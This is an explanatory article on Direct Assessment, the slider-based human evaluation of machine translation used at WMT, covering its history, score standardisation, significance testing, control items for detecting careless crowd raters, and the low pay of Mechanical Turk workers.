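# Direct Assessment: rating machine-generated text on a continuous slider, with quality-control items

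## What Direct Assessment is and what it replaced

Direct Assessment (DA) measures the quality of machine translation and other machine-generated text by having people score it one piece at a time. For machine translation, the rater sees a human translation of a sentence in gray and a machine translation of the same sentence in black, but does not see the original. The rater drags a slider to show how strongly they agree with the statement "The black text adequately expresses the meaning of the gray text". The slider's position becomes a score between 0 and 100. The next pair of texts then appears, and the rater cannot go back.

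Developers average hundreds of human scores to tell whether this year's translation system beats last year's, or a competitor's. For everyday work they rely on automatic metrics such as BLEU, a formula that counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. But researchers decide which metrics to trust by checking them against human scores, so faults in those scores can lead them to trust the wrong metrics. In *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues aimed to make human scores both cheap and dependable, using hidden control items to expose careless raters. They put the cost at around US$40 per system for one language direction and one question.

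Direct Assessment (DA) developed around WMT, a yearly workshop on machine translation (since 2016 a conference) where research groups translate the same test texts and human judges rank the results. Work on DA began in 2013, and WMT made it the official human evaluation in 2017. The protocol that replaced it still uses the slider, but raters mark errors before they give a score.

A *system* is one entry in such a comparison. The *source* is the original text, and a *segment* is the unit that a rater scores, which was a sentence in the early work and has often been a paragraph since 2023. A *reference* is a human translation that serves as the standard of comparison. Raters may be researchers, professional translators or *crowd workers*, people who take on small paid tasks through a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Adequacy* is how fully an output expresses the meaning of the source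 or reference, and *fluency* is how natural and well-formed the output is, regardless of its meaning. A system that translated every German sentence into the same perfect English sentence would be fluent but not adequate. *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation*, by Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, reviews earlier methods and traces both criteria to US government guidelines for grading human translators, which the defence research agency DARPA adopted for machine translation in the 1990s.

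### Marks out of five

WMT started with five-point scales. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) describes the first round. Volunteers, many of them from the competing teams, saw five outputs for the same sentence and scored each from 1 to 5 for adequacy and fluency. For adequacy, 1 meant the output kept none of the meaning and 5 meant it kept all of it. For fluency, 1 meant "incomprehensible" and 5 meant "flawless English". The volunteers had no instructions beyond the scale labels.

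Raters used the scales very differently. One rater's fluency marks averaged 2.33 and another's 3.67, though part of that gap may come from the systems each happened to see. Raters also tended to turn the marks into a ranking. A rater might give 5, 4 and 3 to a perfect output, a slightly flawed one and a worse one, but give 4, 3 and 2 to three muddled outputs. The best muddled output would then get the same 4 as the slightly flawed one, despite being a far worse translation. With 300 to 400 judgments per system for each question, the marks showed a statistically significant difference, at the usual confidence level, between only about half of the pairs of systems. Koehn and Monz calculated that with half as many judgments, the share would have fallen to about 40%.

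A year later the organisers put the scales to a direct test. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had raters mark some outputs out of five and rank others from best to worst, and compared how well people agreed under each method. Their measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck. If two raters agree on a share P(A) of the items, and would agree on a share P(E) by chance, then

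κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than guessing. Two raters gave the same output the same adequacy mark 38% of the time. Random guesses among five marks would match 20% of the time, so kappa between raters is (0.38 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.23. The same calculation for items that one person judged twice gives agreement within a rater.

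| Method at WMT 2007 | Identical judgments, two raters | Kappa between raters | Kappa within a rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, five-point | 40% | 0.250 | 0.537 |
| Adequacy, five-point | 38% | 0.226 | 0.468 |
| Ranking whole sentences | 58% | 0.373 | 0.623 |

By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 count as "fair" agreement and values from 0.4 to 0.6 as "moderate". Ranking produced the highest agreement, but agreement was not very high with any method.

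Ranking's lead in agreement was also smaller than it appears in the table. Kappa treats a 3 against a 4 on a five-point scale as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. When Callison-Burch and colleagues converted the adequacy marks to rankings and checked only whether both raters had put output A above output B, kappa rose to 0.307 (the 0.31 that later papers quote for adequacy). That closes more than half of the gap to the ranking task. The other argument for ranking was speed. Raters took 20 seconds per sentence to rank and 26 to give marks, but marking produced two judgments instead of one.

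The organisers dropped the scales anyway. In *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2008) called fluency and adequacy judgments "slow and unreliable" and kept the ranking. Graham and colleagues later objected in their review that WMT had switched from two questions to one and from marks to ranks at the same time. Either change could have produced the better agreement, even if the other reduced it.

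### Ranking five outputs

For the following years, *relative ranking* was the core of the official evaluation. A rater saw five systems' outputs for one source sentence and ranked them, with ties allowed. Each ranking yielded ten pairwise comparisons. A system's score was the share of its comparisons that it won or tied, as Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2011) explain in *Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*. That year, more than 130 people spent a total of 361 hours ranking outputs.

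Graham and colleagues report that agreement between raters fell from a kappa of 0.40 in 2011 to 0.33 in 2012 and 0.26 in 2013, then rose to 0.37 in 2014. Kappas within raters were 0.58, 0.41, 0.48 and 0.52 in the same years, so people often contradicted their own earlier rankings. Sources differ slightly on the earlier years. The 2011 organisers reported a kappa between raters of 0.375, or 0.320 without the easy comparisons in which one of the "systems" was secretly the human reference.

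These numbers are bad, but they don't reliably measure how careful the raters were. In 2011 the organisers began estimating chance agreement from the data instead of assuming it was one in three, so earlier years are not strictly comparable. More importantly, kappa falls when systems are close in quality, because even attentive raters can disagree about a near-tie. Callison-Burch and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.264 for German-to-English, where many systems were nearly equal, and 0.477 for Spanish-to-English, where two entries were obviously weak.

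Some of the inconsistency is harder to excuse. In *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) found that two systems in the previous year's data had produced the same Czech sentence. One rater ranked the pair twice, giving the identical sentences ranks 2 and 5 the first time and 5 and 4 the second. The researchers also had six people compare two Czech systems on 63 sentences, and all six agreed on only 24% of them. Two of the six were the systems' main authors, and each, judging blind, slightly preferred his own system.

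Even perfectly consistent rankings would not show how much better one output is than another. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) make this their main complaint in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* A system that is slightly better than its rival on nine sentences but produces gibberish on the tenth wins 90% of the comparisons, yet a reader might still prefer the rival. Comparing a 2007 ranking with a 2012 ranking also doesn't measure progress, because each one records only which systems beat which that year.

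A system's score could also depend on which outputs it was compared with. Raters saw five entries at a time, drawn at random from a field that in 2010 reached 25 systems plus the hidden human reference for German-to-English. A system that by chance appeared often beside the reference would lose more comparisons, but the measured effect was modest. For English-to-German, Bojar and colleagues found a correlation of −0.433 between how often a system met the reference and how well it scored, which with 18 systems falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Across all eight language pairs the correlation was only −0.107, and for Spanish-to-English it was positive. The treatment of ties had a more visible effect. One Czech system beat another by 65.6% to 62.1% when ties counted as wins, but lost to it by 45.0% to 49.4% when they did not.

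The last problem is that n systems form n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so doubling the number of systems roughly quadruples the number of pairs. In 2011, counting the hidden reference as an entry, Czech-to-English had 9 entries and 36 pairs, and raters supplied about 138 comparisons for each pair. English-to-German had 23 entries and 253 pairs, and raters supplied only about 52 comparisons per pair, even though they made more than twice as many in total. Comparisons with a third system help a little, since a system that beats a strong rival is probably strong itself. But simulations that Graham and colleagues cite still point to roughly quadratic growth in the judgments needed, and suggest that WMT may have needed up to three times the judgments it collected in 2012.

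### Reliable for what?

DA's design addresses most of these complaints. Slider scores show how much better one output is than another. A rater sees one output per screen, so no other output on that screen can affect its score. Each extra system needs only its own batch of ratings. Because the rater compares two texts in one language, the organisers no longer have to find bilinguals, who are scarce, or rely on the competitors for ratings.

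Direct Assessment brings back absolute scores, which WMT had dropped. Raters had failed to agree on scores from 1 to 5, but Graham and colleagues argue that a 0-to-100 scale can work without agreement. Each rater can be harsh or generous as long as they are consistent with themselves, because the organisers adjust for each rater's habits and then average over many ratings.

Whether that reply works depends on what the score is used for. People call slider scores "reliable" in at least three senses, and they regularly take evidence for one as evidence for another.

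*Consistency* is whether a rater gives the same output a similar score an hour later, and whether other raters score it similarly. Kappa measures this for ranks and categories. It does not work for a slider, because raters rarely repeat an exact score, so DA has no kappa to compare directly with the ranking figures above.

*Telling systems apart* depends on average ratings. Single ratings can vary widely while the mean of a thousand barely moves, because random errors cancel out. Inconsistent raters can therefore still produce a dependable ranking if there are enough ratings and the systems differ enough, but noisy ratings are not good enough for scoring one particular sentence. Consistency alone doesn't make ratings useful either, since a rater who gives everything a 70 is perfectly consistent but provides no information about which system is better.

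A score has *validity* if it measures translation quality. Quality is what psychologists call a construct, something that people can recognise but cannot measure directly, and Graham and colleagues borrow psychologists' tests of validity in their review. The 2007 organisers saw that fluency and adequacy marks rose and fell together and suspected that the distinction between them was false, whereas in psychology a correlation between two things that ought to be related counts in favour of the measure. The 2007 correlation does not firmly support either interpretation, because raters gave both marks at the same time, which could have inflated it.

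Collecting more ratings does not improve validity if the raters share an error. Bojar and colleagues give an example from the Czech data. In the English source, a company called FCC awarded a tunnel in Slovenia, but in the Czech reference, FCC *was awarded* the tunnel. Two machine translations followed the English. Of six raters who could see both the source and the reference, three marked the translations as fine and three marked them as wrong. Any number of DA raters who saw only the reference would have good reason to mark both translations down.

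## The rating screen and the calculation of scores

A rater accepts a task of 100 screens and answers the same question on every one. In an adequacy task, the question is how well the black text expresses the meaning of the gray text. In a fluency task, the output appears alone, and the rater indicates how much they agree with the statement "The text is fluent English", or the equivalent for another target language. The ends of the slider stand for "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree".

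### Reasons for the design

Graham and colleagues show raters one output at a time and don't let them go back, to keep better or worse outputs from affecting its score. This doesn't remove comparison altogether, because people remember what they have just read. As Knowles (2021) notes in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, the WMT organisers accept that raters adjust their use of the scale to the general quality of what they see.

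Because the source is hidden, the organisers don't need to find bilingual raters. WMT had often used judges with only a working knowledge of the source language, sometimes by their own estimate. Its ranking screens showed both the source and a reference, and Graham and colleagues suspected in 2014 that some judges read the source carefully while others skipped it and compared the outputs with the reference. Without the source, all raters do the same, easier task, which any literate native speaker can attempt. The method then depends on the reference being right. Source-based DA later removed this dependence by going back to bilingual raters.

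The agreement statements replaced the adjectives on WMT's old five-point scales. The old fluency scale ran from "incomprehensible" to "flawless English", with "disfluent English" for a 2 and "non-native English" for a 3. These labels describe different kinds of English more than equal steps on a scale. *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013) cites medical research in which patients' ratings of their own health depended heavily on the exact wording of the labels. With a statement, raters only indicate how much they agree, so the same two end labels work for fluency, adequacy or anything else. Any remaining bias in the scale is at least the same for every question.

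Five categories also force choices that raters may not want to make. Someone who thinks an output deserves about three and a half might give it a 3 today and a 4 tomorrow. Psychologists had avoided this since the 1920s with the *visual analogue scale*, a printed line, usually 100 millimetres long, on which people marked their answer with an X. DA's slider is the on-screen version. It has 100 positions, so it is not strictly continuous, but 10 points span only about 60 pixels, and few raters could aim more finely than a single point. The slider starts in the centre and has marks at the middle and the quarters. The designers deliberately left off the numbers, presumably so that raters would not settle on round ones.

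Graham, Baldwin and colleagues tested eight versions of the fluency screen in *Crowd-Sourcing of Human Judgments of Machine Translation Fluency*. One slider had no marks and another displayed a running number. In two versions, raters judged instead whether the writer was fluent in English or whether the text was "clearly written". Another version added a reference. The researchers collected about 91,000 ratings but reported consistency only for all the versions together, so the experiment does not show that the marked, unnumbered slider was the best choice. WMT evidently did not consider it essential to leave out numbers, since by 2017 its slider displayed 0 and 100% at the ends, according to *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task* (Bojar, Graham and Kamran, 2017).

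The texts are shown as images so that workers cannot copy them into a program that calculates a plausible score. This defence is now weak because software can easily read text in images. The original instructions also conceal that a machine produced the text, in case raters hold that against it.

Raters judge fluency in a separate task partly because they don't need a reference translation to do it. Without a reference, a system can't gain fluency points by happening to choose the same words as the human translator. BLEU is often criticised for rewarding such matches, and adequacy scores may have the same problem. Separate tasks also keep a rater's opinion of the meaning from influencing the fluency score, as it could when WMT collected both scores at once.

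For Spanish-to-English, reliable raters averaged 25.5 seconds per adequacy rating and 12.3 seconds per fluency rating. WMT's judges had spent 50.9 seconds per output when ranking the same language pair in 2012, and Graham and colleagues present DA as taking about half the time. But ranking five outputs on one screen yields ten comparisons, so the judges produced one about every 25 seconds. That is almost exactly the time for one adequacy rating, so DA's advantage has to come from how useful each rating is.

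### From slider positions to system scores

Some raters are generous, and some use only the middle of the slider. To correct for both habits, the organisers convert each raw score x into a *standardised score*, or *z-score*:

z = (x − the rater's mean score) / (the standard deviation of the rater's scores)

The standard deviation measures how widely a rater's scores spread around their mean. Suppose rater 1 has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and gives an output 80. Rater 2 has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, and gives an output 60. Both scores become +1.0, because each is one standard deviation above that rater's mean.

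A system's score is the mean of its z-scores. In this invented example, two systems each receive four ratings, with z-scores in brackets:

| | Ratings from rater 1 | Ratings from rater 2 | Raw mean | Mean z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 80 (+1.0) | 60 (+1.0), 50 (+0.5), 30 (−0.5) | 55.0 | +0.50 |
| System Y | 75 (+0.5), 70 (0), 65 (−0.5) | 40 (0) | 62.5 | 0.00 |

System Y is 7.5 points ahead of system X on raw scores, but only because the generous rater gave three of Y's four ratings. On z-scores, X is ahead by half a standard deviation.

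To avoid such lopsided assignments, DA puts roughly equal numbers of outputs from each system in every 100-item task, so a harsh rater lowers all the systems' scores about equally. As a result, raw and standardised scores ranked the systems in nearly the same order in the experiments of Graham and colleagues. The clearest exception was an English-to-Spanish entry, System C, whose raw mean of 60.4 was below System E's 61.4 and System F's 61.5. After standardising, System C tied with System E at 0.05, ahead of System F at 0.03. These gaps are too small to give much confidence in either order.

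Knowles reconstructed a few more rules of WMT's calculation by reproducing the official results. WMT excludes raters who gave every item the same score, because the formula would divide by their standard deviation of zero. A rater's mean and standard deviation include the scores for hidden control items, but a system's average excludes degraded items and the references that serve as controls. If a system's output for one segment has several ratings, WMT averages those first and then averages across segments, so that every segment counts equally. From 2017, when several systems produced the same translation, one rating could count for all of them, so identical sentences could no longer receive different ranks on the same screen, as they had in the Czech data.

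In *crowd-alone*, the software that the designers released for running DA, Graham advises collecting at least 500 ratings per system before calculating a mean. The software produces both raw and standardised means, and WMT published both but ranked systems by the standardised ones. The raw mean remains useful because a z-score has no units and no fixed zero. A system with a standardised mean of +0.2 did somewhat better than the other material its raters saw, but all of that material may have been terrible.

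### What standardising assumes

Standardising scores makes sense only if raters broadly agree about which translations are good. If one rater scores literal translations high and another scores them low, giving both raters' scores the same mean and spread will not remove that disagreement.

It also assumes that raters saw similar mixes of systems and similarly difficult texts. Suppose one rater's scores average 65 and another's average 50, and the two rated different outputs. The first rater may be more lenient, but may also have rated better systems or easier sentences, and could even be the harsher of the two. As Knowles points out, we can't tell which from the scores alone. Subtracting each rater's mean removes any real difference in quality along with the difference in leniency.

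Knowles illustrates the problem with a task of only four items. If the raw scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, each output scored 50 gets a z-score of 0. If one of those 50s were a 0, the z-score of the other output would rise to +0.39, and if it were a 100, that z-score would fall to −0.39, even though the rater's opinion of the output had not changed. A 0 might come from a deliberately degraded item and a 100 from a human reference, so z-scores can shift with the choice of control items as well as the choice of systems.

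The danger is much smaller in a full-sized task, provided that the outputs are selected at random. An original DA task has 70 different system outputs. If output scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance will typically move the average of 70 independent outputs by about 25/√70, or 3 points. Raters can easily differ in leniency by more than that, so standardising should do more good than harm. The calculation does not hold when a task contains a few whole documents, because sentences from the same document tend to be similar in difficulty. WMT later moved to such tasks, which visibly affected its rankings.

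### Significance tests, ties and clusters

A higher mean may be due to chance, so the organisers compare every pair of systems with the *Wilcoxon rank-sum test*. The test pools the z-scores of both systems, ranks them from lowest to highest, and adds up each system's ranks. If one system is better, its z-scores will tend to have high ranks and its sum will be high.

Systems X and Y from the example have eight ratings between them. Equal z-scores each get the average of the positions they occupy, so the two lowest ratings, both −0.5, get 1.5 each. System X's ratings get 1.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 7.5, for a total of 22, and system Y's total is 14. There are 70 ways to divide eight ratings into two groups of four, and 14 of them would give system X a total of 22 or more. The *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this favourable to system X if the systems were really equal, is 14/70, or 0.20.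 This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test does not find a significant difference between the systems. Real evaluations have hundreds or thousands of ratings per system, so much smaller differences can be significant.

Because the test uses only the order of the ratings, it discards some of the information the slider was meant to capture. An output that scores 5 lowers a system's mean far more than one that scores 35, but if both are below everything else in the pool, they have the same effect on the test. A system that occasionally produces very bad outputs can therefore have a clearly lower mean without the difference being significant.

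Graham and colleagues use a one-sided test, which looks only for evidence that the higher-ranked system is better, because they argue that the order is already known when testing begins. That order comes from the same ratings that are being tested. If two systems are equally good, one will still come out ahead by luck, and testing only in that direction finds a false difference about 10% of the time instead of 5%, which matters most for close results. With 12 systems there are 66 pairs, so if all 12 were equally good, the procedure would find six or seven false differences on average.

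Fluency can't decide a ranking alone, so Graham and colleagues use the fluency result only if the adequacy test finds no significant difference. Four of their Spanish-to-English systems show how this works:

| System | Mean adequacy z-score | Mean fluency z-score |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| G | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| J | −0.03 | 0.04 |

System C scores slightly higher on adequacy than System B, but the difference is not significant. System B ranks higher because it is significantly more fluent. System J is more fluent than System G, but System G is significantly better on adequacy, so the fluency scores don't count. For English-to-Spanish, fluency helped break a five-way tie for second place.

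This rule could produce a circular ranking, in which system P beats system Q on fluency, Q beats R on fluency, and R beats P on adequacy. That would require fluency and adequacy scores to conflict, and in these experiments they mostly agreed. When WMT made DA its official method in 2017, it collected only adequacy ratings, so systems that tied on adequacy stayed tied.

WMT summarises the pairwise tests as *clusters*. As Knowles explains, the organisers list the systems by mean z-score and draw a horizontal line below any system that is significantly better than every system lower down. Suppose the order is P, Q, R, S. P beats the other three, so a line goes below it. Q beats S but not R, and R doesn't beat S, so there are no more lines and Q, R and S form one cluster. Systems in a cluster aren't necessarily tied, although readers often assume they are. Here Q is significantly better than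 S, but they share a cluster because the tests can't separate R from either of them.

### Scoring single segments

Researchers sometimes need a dependable score for a single translation. The main example is WMT's metrics task, a separate competition for automatic metrics, where the organisers also check metrics segment by segment. One slider rating is too noisy for this. In the 2013 fluency experiment by Graham and colleagues, two different raters who had both passed a strict quality check still differed by about 25 points on average when scoring the same output.

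The solution is to have many people rate the same output and average their standardised scores. For the 2017 metrics task, Bojar and colleagues sampled 560 outputs per language pair and collected 15 ratings of each, for a total of 8,400 ratings per pair. They chose 15 because Graham, Mathur and Baldwin had found in experiments published in 2015 that, when at least 15 ratings were averaged, a second set of ratings gave nearly the same segment scores as the first.

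That is plausible because, if raters' errors are independent, averaging n ratings shrinks the typical error by a factor of √n. If two raters differ by 25 points on average, the averages of two groups of 15 raters would differ by about 25/√15, or 6.5 points. Standardising should reduce the gap further, since part of it comes from raters being harsh or lenient.

Repeated ratings are a wasteful way to score a whole system. Suppose a system has N ratings, with k ratings for each segment. If true quality varies between segments with variance s², and ratings of the same segment vary with variance r², then the variance of the system's mean is

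(k·s² + r²) / N

The standard error, or typical error, of the system's mean is smallest when k, the number of ratings per segment, is 1, so that every rating goes to a new segment. For example, scores might have a standard deviation of 15 points between segments and 20 points between ratings of the same segment. With 1,500 ratings, rating each of 1,500 segments once gives a standard error of about 0.65 points, while rating each of 100 segments fifteen times gives 1.6 points. The second design would produce good estimates for the 100 translations but a rather poor one for the system, so WMT gathered extra ratings for the metrics task instead of relying on those it used to rank systems.

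It could not always get them. For five language pairs with English as the source, the ratings came from volunteer researchers and there were too few repeats. Bojar and colleagues turned these ratings into better-or-worse judgments. They compared outputs for the same source segment and kept a pair only if the scores were more than 25 points apart, which is the distance between marks on the slider. English-to-Czech had 67,404 possible pairs, of which 32,810 passed. English-to-Turkish had only 597, of which 247 passed. Leaving ties aside, a metric's result was

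τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs that the metric put in the same order as the raters, and D is the number that it put in the opposite order. A perfect metric would get 1 and random guessing would average 0.

A 25-point gap between two single ratings is weak evidence that one translation is better, because crowd workers could differ by that much over the same translation. The volunteers probably rated more consistently. Random mistakes in the human judgments pull every metric's τ towards zero. Over 32,810 pairs, these mistakes are unlikely to favour one metric much, but with 247 pairs, chance could easily determine which of two similar metrics scores higher.

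## Quality-control items and how unreliable raters are removed

Averaging cancels random mistakes, but it doesn't remove the effect of raters who never read the texts. Someone who moves the slider at random gives every system the same average in the long run, which pulls the systems' scores together. If 65 of every 100 ratings came from random clicking, a true 10-point lead would shrink to 3.5 points, and the organisers would need roughly eight times as many ratings to detect it. Graham and colleagues discarded about 65% of their Spanish-to-English adequacy ratings when they repeated WMT's 2012 evaluation on Mechanical Turk, though many of those ratings probably came from people who were trying.

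In 2012, WMT filtered crowd work by checking it against experts' answers. The experts were inconsistent too, so Direct Assessment checks raters against their own scores instead. This means a rater with unusual tastes can still pass.

Mechanical Turk's screening tools did little to keep out unreliable raters. In the 2013 fluency experiment, Graham and colleagues admitted only workers whose previous employers had approved at least 95% of their work. One worker still finished 100 ratings in 22 seconds, which suggests they used a program. Workers could probably inflate their approval rates by completing unpaid tasks, which employers had little reason to check. Restricting the work to Amazon's "master workers" attracted hardly any workers, at least at the pay offered. An entrance test wouldn't have kept out unreliable raters either, because a worker could get someone else to take it, or pass it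 honestly and then stop trying.

### The 100-item task

Most Mechanical Turk tasks were a single screen, and researchers could not easily arrange for the same worker to see two particular screens. Bundling 100 ratings into one task let the designers hide pairs of related items in it:

| System outputs | Control items paired with them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 degraded items, which are damaged copies of these outputs |
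| 10 | 10 repeat items, which are exact copies |
| 10 | 10 references for the same source sentences |
| 40 | none |

That makes 70 system outputs and 30 control items. The repeat items also come from systems, so 80 of the 100 ratings are of system outputs.

At least 40 other ratings separate the two members of a pair. In their 2014 experiment, Graham and colleagues did this by dividing the task into ten sets of ten items. An item in set 1 has its partner in set 6, an item in set 2 in set 7, and so on. The software shuffles items only within each set, so a rater can't predict where the control items will be. In half of the pairs, the damaged version comes first. At 25.5 seconds per adequacy rating, 40 ratings take 17 minutes, so few raters will remember exactly where they put the slider.

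### How to damage a translation

For adequacy tasks, the software deletes a run of words, as if the translation system had skipped a phrase. The designers tried smaller deletions and compared the results with experts' judgments. Taking two words out of a long, poor translation often made little difference, so they made the deletion grow with length:

| Words in the output | Words deleted | Share of the output |
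|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1 | 33–50% |
| 4–5 | 2 | 40–50% |
| 6–8 | 3 | 38–50% |
| 9–15 | 4 | 27–44% |
| 16–20 | 5 | 25–31% |
| over 20 | one fifth | about 20% |

The 2014 paper rounds the fifth up, and the later article rounds it down. Rounding down oddly means that a 24-word output loses four words while a 20-word output loses five.

Deleting five words from the invented 16-word output "The minister said on Tuesday that the bridge would reopen before the end of the month" might leave "The minister said on Tuesday before the end of the month", which no longer mentions the bridge reopening. Other deletions can do less harm, and if the translation was already gibberish, a rater may reasonably give both versions a 5.

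Fluency tasks need another kind of damage, because a shortened sentence can still be good English. The software picks two words and inserts a copy of each elsewhere in the sentence, but never next to the original word or at either end. The example might become "The minister said bridge on Tuesday that the bridge would reopen before Tuesday the end of the month." Two copied words were enough for sentences of any length. This method would not work for adequacy, because repeating words doesn't remove any of the meaning.

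### The test

Graham and colleagues calculate the difference between the two scores in every repeat pair and every degraded pair. The differences in repeat pairs show how much a rater's scores vary when the text is the same. If the rater is paying attention, the differences in degraded pairs should be larger. The researchers check this with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which they also use to compare systems, and keep the rater only if p is below 0.05.

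Suppose one rater has these gaps, in points:

- Repeat pairs: 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14
- Degraded pairs: 4, 10, 13, 18, 20, 22, 25, 28, 31, 35

An equivalent way to do the rank-sum test is to compare each degraded gap with each repeat gap, 100 comparisons in all, and count how often the degraded gap is larger. Statisticians call this count U. The degraded gap of 4 is larger than two of the repeat gaps, the 10 is larger than seven, and the 13 is larger than nine. The other seven degraded gaps are larger than all ten repeat gaps. So

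U = 2 + 7 + 9 + (7 × 10) = 88

If the damage made no difference to the rater, U would average 50. Of the 184,756 ways to divide twenty different gaps into two groups of ten, only 266 give a U of 88 or more. The one-sided p-value is therefore about 0.0014 (a common approximation gives 0.002), and the rater passes easily.

A random clicker might produce these gaps instead:

- Repeat pairs: 5, 12, 19, 27, 33, 41, 48, 56, 64, 77
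- Degraded pairs: 3, 9, 16, 24, 35, 38, 45, 59, 70, 81

The degraded gaps are often huge, but so are the repeat gaps. U is 49 and p is a little over 0.5, so the rater fails. A rater who gives every item a 70 also fails, because all of their gaps are zero.

With ten pairs of each kind, U must be at least 73 for a rater to pass. Raters who click at random have slightly less than a one in twenty chance of reaching that, so about 14 out of 319 of them would pass.

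Raters who pass then face a second check, which removes those whose first and second scores on repeat items differ significantly. It removed almost nobody. In the repeat of the 2012 evaluation, it removed no adequacy raters and only two fluency raters, and in the 2014 experiment, 282 of the 283 adequacy raters who had passed the first check also passed the second. Passing is weak evidence of consistency, because the check tests for an overall shift between first and second scores. A random clicker's scores are as likely to rise as to fall, so most random clickers would pass too.

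In the 2013 and 2014 experiments, the researchers used a simpler version of the main test. They ignored the repeat gaps and tested whether a rater's scores for the degraded items were significantly lower than for the originals. A rater who always scores degraded items 5 points lower, but whose repeat scores also differ by about 5 points, will pass this simpler test and probably fail the gap test.

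The gap test is hard to pass with only ten pairs. Among raters who had passed the simple test in 2013, Graham and colleagues found that two scores for the same output differed by 13.3 points on average, while degraded items scored 21.3 points below the originals. If the errors of a rater with these averages follow a bell curve, the degraded gap will be larger in about 70 of the 100 comparisons, just short of the 73 needed to pass. This fairly typical rater would therefore fail more often than not after a single task.

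### Who passed

In the repeat of the 2012 evaluation, the pass rate for Spanish-to-English adequacy was under a third:

| | Raters who passed | Tasks by those raters | Tasks paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish-to-English adequacy | 94 of 319 (29%) | 192 of 543 (35%) | 410 (76%) |
| Spanish-to-English fluency | 53 of 102 (52%) | 152 of 288 (53%) | 260 (90%) |
| English-to-Spanish adequacy | 21 of 45 (47%) | 204 of 278 (73%) | 245 (88%) |
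| English-to-Spanish fluency | 21 of 37 (57%) | 211 of 336 (63%) | 250 (74%) |

Graham and colleagues conclude that the English speakers on Mechanical Turk did worse work than the Spanish speakers. Judging from the table, the number of tasks each rater completed may also explain part of the difference. The test covers all of a rater's tasks together, and if the rater fails, all of them are discarded. The 21 people who passed English-to-Spanish adequacy had completed nearly ten tasks each, so the test had almost 100 degraded pairs from each. Spanish-to-English adequacy raters averaged only 1.7 tasks. A slightly noisy but honest rater is much more likely to fail with 17 pairs than with 100.

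Under the simple test used earlier, 49% of 536 raters passed in 2013. In 2014, 58% passed for fluency and 52% for adequacy. Pass rates varied a great deal by language. In 2013, raters who passed had done fewer than a third of the German tasks, but a far larger share of the French and Spanish ones. Hardly anyone took the Czech tasks, so the researchers dropped English-to-Czech.

### Refusing payment

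Raters who failed the test were still paid unless the designers were sure that they had clicked at random or used a program. The designers accepted that someone could work in good faith and still be too inconsistent, or not read well enough, to pass.

To decide this, they compared a rater's mean scores for degraded items, ordinary outputs and references. Graham and colleagues give examples from 2013:

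| Rater | Degraded items | System outputs | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 19.4 | 41.8 | 88.8 |
| L | 57.0 | 59.1 | 60.7 |
| D | 87.6 | 85.2 | 81.3 |

Rater C clearly read the texts. Rater D scored the damaged texts highest and the human translations lowest. Rater L's mean scores are almost as flat as D's, but they are in the right order. The researchers singled out only D's work for rejection.

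References are especially useful as quality-control items in adequacy tasks. When the item to rate is the reference itself, the gray and black texts are identical, so anyone who looks at them should give a score near 100. Many workers failed this check, even though it seems easy.

Graham's software flags a worker whose three means are very close, who finishes a task very quickly, who gives the same score many times in a row, or whose work the researchers have rejected before. The researcher makes the final decision. A long completion time doesn't show whether the worker was careful, since a worker can click through the task in a minute and wait half an hour before submitting it.

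Under the lenient payment rule, researchers pay for ratings they can't use. For Spanish-to-English adequacy, they paid for 410 tasks and used 192, so each usable task cost more than twice its listed price. Low-quality workers also roughly doubled the cost in the 2014 experiment.

### Low pay

An adequacy task of 100 ratings paid US$0.90 and took 42.5 minutes at 25.5 seconds per rating, or about US$1.27 an hour. A fluency task paid US$0.50 and took about 20 minutes, or US$1.46 an hour. In 2013 the designers acknowledged that crowd work paid well below the minimum wage in most developed countries.

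Graham and colleagues defended the low pay partly on grounds of quality. When they raised it to US$1 or more per task in a pilot, they attracted substantially more workers whose ratings were useless but not quite bad enough to reject, so they concluded that pay had to stay low. However, they give no figures for the pilot, and the 2014 experiment raised pay to US$1 for some French and German tasks because too few people were doing them at the original rate. They also cite the explanation that Mechanical Turk had no good way to identify reliable workers, so higher pay attracted everyone, including people who just wanted to collect the money quickly. They suggested using control-item results to build a reputation for each worker, so that researchers could offer good raters more.

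The designers called these workers "aggressive optimizers" rather than cheats, because the researchers were also trying to get as much as possible for as little as possible. They considered the argument that workers took the tasks voluntarily and that some income was better than none. Krystal Kauffman, who turned to Mechanical Turk in 2015 after an illness and relied on it as a full-time job, rejects that argument. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes the work as typically underpaid and says there was "no meaningful choice" about accepting it.

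### Attention is not the same as skill

To pass, a rater has to notice that a fifth to a half of the words are missing. Passing is good evidence that the rater was paying some attention, but it gives little indication of whether they would notice a wrong tense, a mistranslated legal term or a missing "not", the kinds of error that separate two good systems. As translation systems improve, the control items become less like the errors raters need to judge.

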